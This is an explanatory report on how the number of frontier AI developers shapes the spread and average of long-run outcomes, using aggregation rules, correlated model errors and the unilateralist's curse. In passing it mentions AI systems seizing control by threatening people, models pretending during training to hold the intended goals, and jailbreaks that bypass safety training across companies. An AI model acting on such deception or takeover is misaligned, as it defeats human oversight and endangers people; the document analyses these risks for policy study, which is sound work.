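# How the number of AI developers affects the spread of long-run outcomes

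## What it means for outcomes to spread out or to shift

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. Training one takes so many chips, so much electricity and so many specialists that only a few organisations attempt it. These organisations are the frontier developers, and N is the number of them.

Regulators usually care about the number of companies in an industry because it affects prices and quality. With frontier AI, the stakes may be much larger. Many researchers, and the heads of several AI companies, think advanced AI could settle the long-run outcome, meaning the lasting state of the world that its development leads to. That outcome could be very good, or it could be a catastrophe that permanently destroys most of the future's value, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of control to AI. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the University of Chicago's Harris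 School of Public Policy, told UChicago Harris (2026) that a recent study of the subject started from market structure: "Should there be one firm? Should there be many firms?"

People who want few AI developers mostly worry that rivalry will make companies hurry, while people who want many mostly worry that a developer that builds advanced AI alone may impose its own preferences and mistakes on the future. Both groups call the arrangement they dislike "riskier", which can mean either that outcomes are worse on average or that they are more varied, with a greater chance of both very bad and very good ones.

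### The frontier developers at the end of 2026

Two public indexes allow a rough count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch arbitrarily set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 150, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts the two new models at the top. Google is close. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, about three points behind the leader at the time (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The record has been rising by 14 points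 a year, according to Epoch AI's figures, so three points amount to between two and three months of progress.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps a separate index on a different scale. On 27 October, Anthropic led it with 58 points, followed by OpenAI with 57 and Google with 50. A day later, Google took the lead with a new model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, the order was Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). So the three companies are close enough that a single release can change their order.

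Behind them, the order depends on the test. Among Chinese models in the October ranking, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, while the best DeepSeek and GLM models scored 32. Yet Kimi came first on one coding test, and Meta's Muse Wonder came first on one office-work test. On another office-work test, Kimi, Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7 all beat Gemini 4 Carbon, then the overall leader.

Counting developers by resources gives a different number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing power of five top developers, and Epoch AI elsewhere lists the five with the most resources as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta. In September 2026, the same five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The economist Li Gan discusses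 the accord in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

N is therefore three if we count only the companies now trading the lead, five if we count by computing power, and about eight if we include the Chinese developers. There is no official cut-off, and Epoch AI says that its own database of companies near the frontier has no formal selection criteria. Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. That lag would matter little in an ordinary market, but it might matter a great deal in a race that a few weeks could decide. The N that matters most for the long run is the one at the time when AI becomes powerful enough to determine long-run outcomes, which may not be the N of December 2026.

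### Shift and spread

To measure how outcomes spread out or shift, we need to score possible futures, with 0 for a future worth nothing and 1 for one about as good as anybody could hope for. The distribution of long-run outcomes is the list of possible scores and the probability of each. Its mean is the average score, weighted by probability. Its variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from that mean.

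A shift moves the whole distribution of outcomes towards better or worse. Spread is how far apart the possible outcomes lie. A mean-preserving spread moves probability towards both extremes without changing the mean. For example, replacing a certain score of 0.5 with an equal chance of 0.3 or 0.7 keeps the average at 0.5 but makes the outcome uncertain.

A slightly richer example has three possible futures, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

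| | Worst (25%) | Middle (50%) | Best (25%) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Shift for the worse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Mean-preserving spread | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Shift for the worse and wider spread | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.045 |

The worst future scores 0.1 in both the second and third rows, so someone who looked only at the worst case would treat the two changes as equally bad, even though only one of them improves the best case. Whether a better best case makes up for a worse worst case depends on a person's values. Someone who ranks prospects by their mean score is indifferent to a mean-preserving spread, while someone who would give up some of the average for protection against the worst futures will reject it.

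Variance does not distinguish outcomes far below the mean from outcomes far above it. For example, a 10% chance of a future scoring 0.2 and a 90% chance of one scoring about 0.53 has the same mean (0.5) and variance (0.01) as a 10% chance of 0.8 and a 90% chance of about 0.47. Most people would not call these prospects equally risky, because the first includes a small chance of a disaster and the second a small chance of a windfall. A claim that more developers "raise the variance" is therefore incomplete without the direction of the added spread, toward worse outcomes or better ones.

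### Good or catastrophic, and nothing between

Much of the writing on AI risk uses a cruder picture with only two outcomes: things go well (1) or there is a catastrophe (0). If the probability of catastrophe is p, the mean is 1 − p. The variance follows in one step. Squaring 0 and 1 changes neither, so the average squared score is also 1 − p, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves

variance = (1 − p) − (1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

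Here a single number, p, determines both the mean and the variance. A mean-preserving spread is therefore impossible, because holding the mean fixed also holds p and the variance fixed. Variance peaks at p = 50%, where both outcomes are equally likely, and falls as either outcome becomes more certain. Raising p therefore always worsens the mean but can widen or narrow the spread. Raising it from 10% to 30% increases the variance from 0.09 to 0.21, while raising it from 60% to 80% worsens the mean by the same amount but reduces the variance from 0.24 to 0.16.

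Gan's calibrated model gives the probability of catastrophe during an AI takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own development, as 53% with two competing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. All three probabilities are above 50%, where variance peaks, so the variance falls as they rise, from about 0.25 to 0.19 to 0.15. In this scenario, more labs make the future less varied, which is bad because catastrophe becomes more likely.

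So with two outcomes the variance tells a reader nothing that p does not. It starts to earn its keep once good futures can differ from one another. Suppose that the futures without a catastrophe have a mean score m and a variance v. The overall mean is then (1 − p)m, and the overall variance is

(1 − p)v + p(1 − p)m².

The right-hand term is the same as before and reflects the gap between catastrophe and everything else. The left-hand term measures how much the surviving futures differ among themselves. With p at 10%, m at 0.6 and v at 0.04, the overall variance is about 0.07. Doubling v raises it to about 0.10 and leaves the mean at 0.54. Outcomes then spread out with no change in the chance of catastrophe. This could happen if, for example, the number of developers affected whose values a surviving world reflected.

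### Three things that "adding a developer" can mean

Suppose that three developers each have four units of resources (chips, money and researchers), twelve in all. "One more developer" could mean that the same twelve units are now split among four developers, with three units each. It could also mean that a newcomer arrives with four more units, for a total of sixteen, or that a newcomer replaces one of the three, so that N stays the same. People arguing about N often switch between these meanings, even though the answer depends on which one is meant.

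In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the case where firms split a fixed pool of resources. Each firm in their model divides its resources between speed and safety, and dividing the pool among more firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. The model fits the question of whether a government should allow two developers to merge or should break one up. It fits less well over several years because the pool is growing fast. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months.

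Developers' resources also matter, separately from how many developers there are. In the same model, giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of advanced AI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at a critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because the firms can spend on safety as well as speed. Comparing three poor developers with four rich ones therefore mixes the effect of adding a developer with the effect of adding resources, and the two may work in opposite directions.

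Gan studies an entrant that brings its own resources, so every lab keeps its computing power as others join. This case is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a newcomer with enough money would not have to take chips from them.

In Gan's model, whether more labs make each lab more reckless depends on what stays fixed as labs join. The main version divides a fixed total of danger among the labs, so if all labs put the same share of their computing power into research, the industry is equally dangerous whether it has two labs or five. Under that assumption, each lab's research share rises with the number of labs, from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95%, the most the model allows, with four. In the alternative version, each lab carries a fixed amount of danger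 of its own, so a new lab adds to the total. Each lab's research share can then fall as labs join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, though Gan notes that this is a numerical result and not a general theorem.

Replacing one developer with another leaves N unchanged but can still change outcomes. If a developer with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe replaces one with a 10% chance, the outlook improves, but a study that only counts developers would miss the improvement. Many real proposals combine replacement with entry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve matters in some environments, partly because private rivals respond by slowing down, as UChicago Harris explains. This finding supports adding a cautious public developer, but not another developer of the usual kind.

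### Spread in the world and doubt about the model

A wide range of predictions can also come from ignorance. Gan repeats the main comparison with the probability of catastrophe for three labs racing at full speed set at 25% instead of 75%. A reader who finds both figures equally believable would average them to 50%, which gives a variance of 0.25, the largest possible. Of that, 0.1875 is the variance implied by either figure alone, and it comes from events that are still undecided, such as accidents, discoveries and future decisions. The other 0.0625 comes from not knowing which figure is right. Better research could remove this second part without making the world safer or reducing the first part.

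The difference matters when N changes. Experts may disagree more about a world with ten developers than about a world with two because nobody has a good model of ten. Their forecasts would then spread out even if the possible futures did not. The split into 0.19 and 0.06 also depends on the reader giving the two figures even odds. When people cannot agree on such odds, or on which models to compare, they face deep uncertainty, and no single variance can summarize their views.

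### How the number of developers can act

The number of developers, N, affects the distribution of outcomes in several ways. If the world ends up with something like the average of what all developers produce, extra developers even out good and bad luck. If a single failure is enough to ruin everything, each extra developer raises the chance of ruin. Both effects are weaker when developers share methods, data, people or hardware, because they then tend to go wrong together. Developers also differ in caution, and the least careful member of a large group is likely to be more careless than the least careful member of a small one. Rivalry, the subject of race models, can tempt all of them to trade safety for speed. The first rival may matter more than the fifth, since a lone developer has nobody to race. A developer that has fallen behind has reason to gamble if only first place is rewarded.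 N also affects whether one dominant actor shapes the world afterwards (a unipolar future) or several do (a multipolar one).

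## How the results of separate developers combine into one outcome

Adding a developer can change the long-run outcome even if every existing developer carries on as before. To isolate that effect, suppose each developer has a 10% chance of failing, meaning that it builds a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals and that the developer cannot stop. Suppose also that the failures are independent and that the 10%, an arbitrary figure, doesn't depend on the number of developers.

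The effect of N then depends on how the separate results combine. A similar question arises for public goods, such as flood protection, which many people contribute to and everyone shares. Economists traditionally assumed that only the sum of the contributions matters. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when anyone's effort might win a single, overwhelmingly important prize.

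Two more rules matter for AI. The first developer to reach some level of capability may settle the outcome alone, or the outcome may reflect the average of what all developers produce.

| Rule | Quantity | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Chance that at least one fails | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| Best shot | Chance that all fail | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1 in 10 billion |
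| First arrival | Chance that the first to arrive fails | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | Expected share that fails | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | Variance of that share | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

### When one failure is enough

Under the weakest-link rule, the world avoids catastrophe only if every developer succeeds. With N independent developers, each failing with probability p, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, the second developer adds nine percentage points to the risk and the tenth adds about four, because another failure makes no difference once one developer has failed.

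More developers therefore always shift outcomes for the worse. The variance in outcomes rises up to the seventh developer, which takes the chance of catastrophe past 50%, and then falls with each additional developer.

Each developer's chance of failure, p, matters as much as the number of developers, N. Ten developers with a 1% chance of failure each are together slightly safer than one developer with a 10% chance.

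This rule fits dangers where attack is much easier than defence. If one AI can design a pandemic that nobody can contain, it hardly matters how well the other AIs behave. The rule also fits theft if a criminal group or hostile state needs only one stolen model. Suppose thieves had a 40% chance of stealing a lone developer's model. Three developers would divide the thieves' attention, which might cut the chance of theft from each to 25%, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to 58%. Gan's alternative model, in which each new lab brings its own danger, uses the same rule.

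### When one success is enough

Under the best-shot rule, catastrophe happens only if every developer fails, which has probability p^N. Adding developers therefore makes catastrophe much less likely and, when p is 10%, also narrows the spread of outcomes.

Knowledge is the best example of how one developer's success can benefit others. If one developer finds a reliable way to make AI systems do what people intend, others can copy it. A trustworthy AI might also protect everyone by finding security holes before an attacker does, or by designing vaccines quickly. In both cases, the developer must share its result or use it on other people's behalf, and must succeed before someone else's failure becomes irreversible.

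Hirshleifer mainly studied how much people would contribute under each rule. He found that they contribute too little when only the sum counts, and that this problem is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. This is a reason for caution about the tiny numbers in the table, which assume fixed behaviour. If five developers each expect somebody else to solve the safety problem, they may make fewer than five serious attempts.

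### When the first to arrive decides

A developer whose AI can speed up its own improvement might get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. The outcome then depends on that developer alone. If each developer has the same 10% chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether there is one developer or ten, so the number of developers neither shifts the distribution of outcomes nor changes its spread.

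The first success tends to come sooner when there are more developers, even if none of them works faster. Suppose each developer has the same small chance of succeeding in any week until it succeeds, and would take ten years on average. With five such developers working independently, the first success would come after two years on average. Governments and safety researchers would have eight fewer years to prepare.

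The rule also stops being neutral if careless developers tend to arrive first. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors takes a step the others would have avoided.

### When the outcome is an average

Suppose that the outcome depends on the share of developers that fail. The expected share is p for any N, but its variance is

p(1 − p)/N.

Going from one developer to ten cuts the variance of the outcome from 0.09 to 0.009. Adding developers narrows the spread of outcomes without changing the average, because some developers' good luck partly offsets others' bad luck.

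Averaging the results of separate developers makes sense for harms that come in degrees. If millions of people take advice from AI systems, a political bias in one company's model does less damage when most people use other models. Someone who expects a world with many superintelligences to be less extreme than a world with one is relying on the same idea. Averaging is a poor guide to extinction, because extinction does not come in degrees.

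Allowing for degrees also changes the outcomes under the other rules. Suppose each developer's result is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. With one developer, the outcome has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.083. With five, the mean is 0.83 if the best result decides the outcome and 0.17 if the worst does, and the variance is 0.02 in both cases. If the outcome is the average of the five results, the mean stays at 0.5 and the variance falls to 0.017. If the first result to arrive decides the outcome, the mean and variance stay at 0.5 and 0.083. In this example, extra developers can make the expected outcome much better or much worse, but they never widen the spread.

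### Draws from an urn

Arguments for having few developers often compare building advanced AI to drawing balls from an urn. The balls are all the advanced AIs that somebody might build, some safe and some unsafe. Each project draws one without knowing which kind it will get, so more projects mean more draws.

A further premise is that attack is easier than defence, so an unsafe AI does more harm than a safe one does good. Humans are easy to kill, and an AI might be able to seize control by threatening a few people in important positions. If a safe AI arrives only a few months before an unsafe one, there may not be enough time to build defences. On this argument, the world should develop new AIs as rarely as possible, inspect each one, and use any safe AI to raise the chance that the next one is safe. The argument doesn't depend on developers racing, though a race would make matters worse.

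The argument is strongest if the claim about attack and defence is right. But it depends on the number of draws, and a single developer that trains ten powerful models in a row also draws ten times. A lone developer can study one model before training the next, while rivals working in parallel find it harder to wait. Still, being alone doesn't guarantee that a developer will stop after a warning sign.

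The main reply is that one project's success can help the others. One careful developer could discover and publish a safety method. It could show experimentally that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power, which would give other companies and governments a reason to act. Or it could prove that a safe AI can also be a commercial success, leaving its rivals without an excuse for neglecting safety. On this view, five projects of which two succeed are better than one project with a two-in-five chance of success.

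This reply has problems too. A company would have to give its competitors a valuable secret, and very few people could check whether its method worked. Evidence of danger might be ambiguous. If governments responded to it by deciding who may train which models, the result would be close to the central control that the other side wanted.

Accidents follow the weakest-link rule in the urn argument, and knowledge follows the best-shot rule in the reply, so both arguments can be true at once. Suppose each developer also has a 20% chance of finding a safety method in time and sharing it, and this method would cut every developer's chance of failure from 10% to 1%.

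| Chance that at least one developer fails | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| A shared method cuts each failure chance to 1% | 8% | 15% | 17% | 16% |
| A shared method removes the danger completely | 8% | 14% | 13% | 7% |

Sharing removes most of the risk that extra developers bring. A lone developer is still safest if the shared method is imperfect, but ten developers are slightly safer than one if the method works completely. So the disagreement is partly about how well a shared method would work and how likely developers are to share it.

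The effect of adding developers may also depend on timing. While AI systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, a bad draw does little harm and another team might learn something useful. Once a single system can design a weapon that could end civilisation, the urn argument becomes much stronger.

### When developers fail together

The calculations so far assume that failures are independent. But AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train their models on much of the same text, so their failures are probably correlated. The correlation, r, is 0 if failures are unrelated and 1 if developers always fail together.

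Correlation weakens averaging. If every pair of developers has the same correlation r, the variance of the share that fails is

[p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)r].

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent developers would produce. That smaller number is the effective number of developers:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

With a correlation r of 0.4, five developers count as about 1.9 independent ones. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so at that correlation even a thousand developers would count as fewer than 2.5.

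An example is more useful for the weakest link and the best shot. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of failure, as before, but all rely on a method with a hidden flaw that has a 5% chance of ruining all five at once. To bring its total to 10%, each developer must also have a 5.26% chance of failing for its own reasons when the shared flaw does not cause a failure, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 is about 0.10.

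All five succeed only if the shared flaw does not occur and each developer avoids its own failure. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.9474^5, or about 72.5%, so the chance that at least one fails is 27.5%, down from 41%.

| Catastrophe happens if | Independent failures | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five fails | 41% | 27.5% |
| At least three of five fail | 0.9% | 5.1% |
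| All five fail | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| The first to arrive fails | 10% | 10% |

Correlation between developers' failures lowers the risk of disaster if a single failure is enough to cause one, because the failures tend to happen in the same worlds. If a single success is enough to prevent disaster, correlation raises the risk, since the chance that all five developers fail goes from 1 in 100,000 to over 5%. Adding more developers hardly reduces that figure, because they would share the flaw that made the others fail.

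For some dangers, the middle case may be the most realistic: well-behaved AIs can contain one or two bad ones but not a majority. In that case, the shared flaw makes catastrophe about six times as likely. People who want developers to use a variety of safety methods implicitly assume that the good AIs can contain the bad ones. If they cannot, variety creates more separate ways for a catastrophe to happen.

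Even a precise value of r doesn't determine the chance that every developer fails. Suppose three developers each have a 50% chance of failing. In one case, either all three fail or exactly one does, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely. In another, either none fail or exactly two do, again with four equally likely outcomes. The correlation between any two developers is zero in both cases, but the chance that all three fail is 25% in the first and zero in the second.

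Correlations between pairs of models seem to understate how often all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of the models failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while standard calculations from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even the low end of that range is above the prediction.

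### How alike today's models are

Nobody has measured the correlation of catastrophic failures, but there is plenty of evidence about ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

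Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If the trend continues, frontier developers will have especially similar models, because their systems are by definition the most capable.

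In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

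Measured correlations between models vary a lot from task to task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while eight other models resembled one another very closely.

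| Source | What it compared | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models judging sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 estimates from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 | 1.8 |
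| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 8 other models | 0.90 | 1.1 |

Choosing models from different developers may do little to reduce how often they make the same errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), pairs of models judged the same claims. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal signals, that share rose slightly. How often two models err together depends on how often each errs as well as on the correlation between their errors, so a more accurate model can be a better check on another model's errors than a less similar one.

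Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and then using the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities had written without consulting one another. The programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed.

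In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote, using models from several companies and three programming languages. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contained them.

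Voting still worked fairly well, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. So correlated copies can be useful if the majority can overrule the others. AI developers have no such voting system, so a company that loses control of its AI cannot rely on competitors to overrule the AI.

All these experiments concern test questions and small programs. We could infer little from them about catastrophes if the worst failures had causes specific to each company, such as one reckless manager. But some of the likely causes are common to all companies. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven methods for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and asked which of seven conditions would make each method fail. Three methods that are cheap and easy to add to current training, including training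 on human ratings of a model's answers, shared almost all their weaknesses. Each might fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to pretend to have the right goals.

Dung and Mai relied more on reasoning than on experiments and describe their conclusions as tentative. In their analysis, two other methods had nearly opposite weaknesses. One has AIs debate each other in front of a judge, and the other edits a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. A developer that combined them might avoid most of the shared weaknesses, if the two methods are compatible.

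Other evidence points more directly to common causes. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the same jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) often work on several companies' models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that when any frontier model behaves in a seriously misaligned way, other developers explain why their own models would not do the same. The correlation between developers' catastrophic failures is therefore probably well above zero, but there is no good basis for choosing between, say, 0.2 and 0.7.

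### The cost of everyone using the same system

Similar systems can cause harm even when none of them fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can wipe out a crop if every field contains the same variety.

In a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms hire one person each from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list, and the firm that hires second has to take the next name on it. If they make their own rankings, the second firm's ranking may correct a mistake in the first's. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can be better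 off using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though together they hire worse people than if neither had used it.

Later work suggests that the damage may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in that model. It is not yet known whether the loss is small in other models.

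Real systems usually share parts without being identical. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared parts make different systems fail the same people. Shared training data reliably did, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. For frontier AI, this suggests that the number of companies can overstate the variety among their systems if they buy the same data, but also that two companies starting from the same model won't necessarily have identical failures.

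### Why a trailing developer may choose a different path

Developers can partly choose how closely their results resemble their rivals'. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Luís Cabral, 2000) studies two firms with fixed research budgets. In every period, each firm chooses between two research paths. If both take the same path, they either both advance one step or both stay where they are. If they take different paths, their results are independent.

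A firm that is far behind has good reason to take a different path from the leader. Suppose that path A succeeds 50% of the time and path B succeeds 40% of the time. If both firms take path A, the gap between them never changes. If only the trailing firm takes path B, it closes the gap by one step 20% of the time, when B succeeds and A fails, and falls one step further behind 30% of the time. Path B is therefore more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it, but the firm has no chance of catching up if it copies the leader.

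The leader has the opposite incentive. It would lose more if the other firm caught up than it would gain from a longer lead, so it wants to copy the trailing firm. In a two-boat sailing race, the leading boat copies the moves of the one behind for the same reason. When the two paths are equally good, each firm chooses at random so that the other cannot predict its choice. When one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more often than the trailing firm does, and its lead tends to grow.

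Cabral's model covers progress but not safety. If different research paths also have different safety problems, failures become less correlated when a laggard leaves the leader's path. If each developer's chance of failure stays the same, this makes it more likely that at least one fails and less likely that both do.

The result has limits. If one path is much better than the other, both firms take it. Cabral also thought it quite important that there were only two firms, because a leader with several rivals cannot copy them all if they take different paths. With three companies trading the lead at the end of 2026 and others close behind, predicting who would copy whom is much harder.

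## What happens when developers differ in caution

The calculations so far mostly gave every developer the same chance of failure, but real developers disagree about what is safe. Suppose five companies could each release a model that would do more harm than good, without needing the others' agreement. If four hold back and one goes ahead, the model is still released. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic company, and a group of ten is likely to include a more optimistic company than a group of two.

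### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Competition can also let the most reckless player set the level of risk for everyone, but the curse can arise without it. Everyone in the model wants what is best for the world, and their estimates are right on average.

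In the model, an action has a true value, V, that nobody knows. Each developer estimates V with an independent random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. If a harmful release has a V of −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a developer wrongly approves the release when its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N developers approves it is then 1 − 0.84^N.

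| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one approves | 16% | 29% | 40% | 58% | 82% |
| Expected highest of the N errors | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| Expected highest estimate of V | −1 | −0.44 | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

With five developers, the highest estimate is positive on average, even though the true value is −1. This is the same problem as the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

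The chance of a harmful release depends on how much developers disagree as well as on how many there are. With five developers, the chance that at least one approves the release is 11% if the standard deviation of their errors is 0.5, and 84% if it is 2. The average opinion is the same in both cases, so the release becomes more likely only because opinions vary more.

The curse does no damage when a release is good. If V is +1, a lone developer wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but five developers all hold back in only one in 10,000 cases. Suppose that half of all releases are worth +1, half are worth −1, and releasing nothing is worth 0. Going from one developer to five then lowers the average value from 0.34 to 0.21 and raises the variance from 0.38 to 0.74, because it is less likely that nothing is released.

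### Ways to lift the curse

Developers could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this where practical. However, people who have seen the same facts may still disagree, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share.

A developer could also demand more than a positive estimate. Its decision only matters if nobody else would go ahead, so it should ask what the release is worth if its own estimate is the highest. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a formula for the best threshold, T. It is the T that maximises the average, over all the values V might have, of

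V × [1 − F(T − V)^N],

where F(T − V) is the chance that one developer's estimate falls below the threshold. If V itself follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four. With four developers, this reduces the chance that someone makes the harmful release from 50% to 9%. The price is a 6% chance that all four hold back a release worth +1, which would otherwise almost never happen.

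Developers could instead leave the decision to the group. If five developers voted, a majority would approve the harmful release only 3% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide, an example from Bostrom and colleagues, would bring the chance back down to 16%. American microbiologists made a collective decision of this kind in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until a conference could agree on guidelines.

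Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the ability to act only because they thought the action was a bad idea and never developed the means. This weakness of votes seems especially relevant to AI, because a vote among frontier developers would exclude everyone who considered frontier AI too dangerous to build.

### Learning from restraint, and blocking good actions

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online essay, argues that sensible actors would learn from one another's restraint. Suppose 15 developers each form a favourable or unfavourable impression of a release, and each impression has a 75% chance of being right. A developer with a favourable impression knows that its choice matters only if the other 14 hold back. If the others would hold back only because their impressions were unfavourable, it should hold back too. But if every developer reasons this way,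 they all hold back whatever their impressions, and their restraint is no longer evidence about the release.

In the essay's equilibrium, a developer with a favourable impression goes ahead about 15% of the time. The chance that somebody makes a harmful release is then 43%, compared with 99% if all 15 developers follow their impressions. Adding more developers never brings the equilibrium chance close to 100%. A majority vote would still do much better, erring less than 2% of the time. In practice, a company may also struggle to tell whether a rival is being cautious or lacks a comparable model.

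The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one developer can block something good. If a worthwhile agreement needs all five developers, and each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the agreement fails 58% of the time. A joint pause in AI development could fail this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has expressed support. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that all these proposals depend on several companies in several countries stopping together, and no company has promised to go first. Extra developers can therefore make a reckless release more likely and a joint pause less likely.

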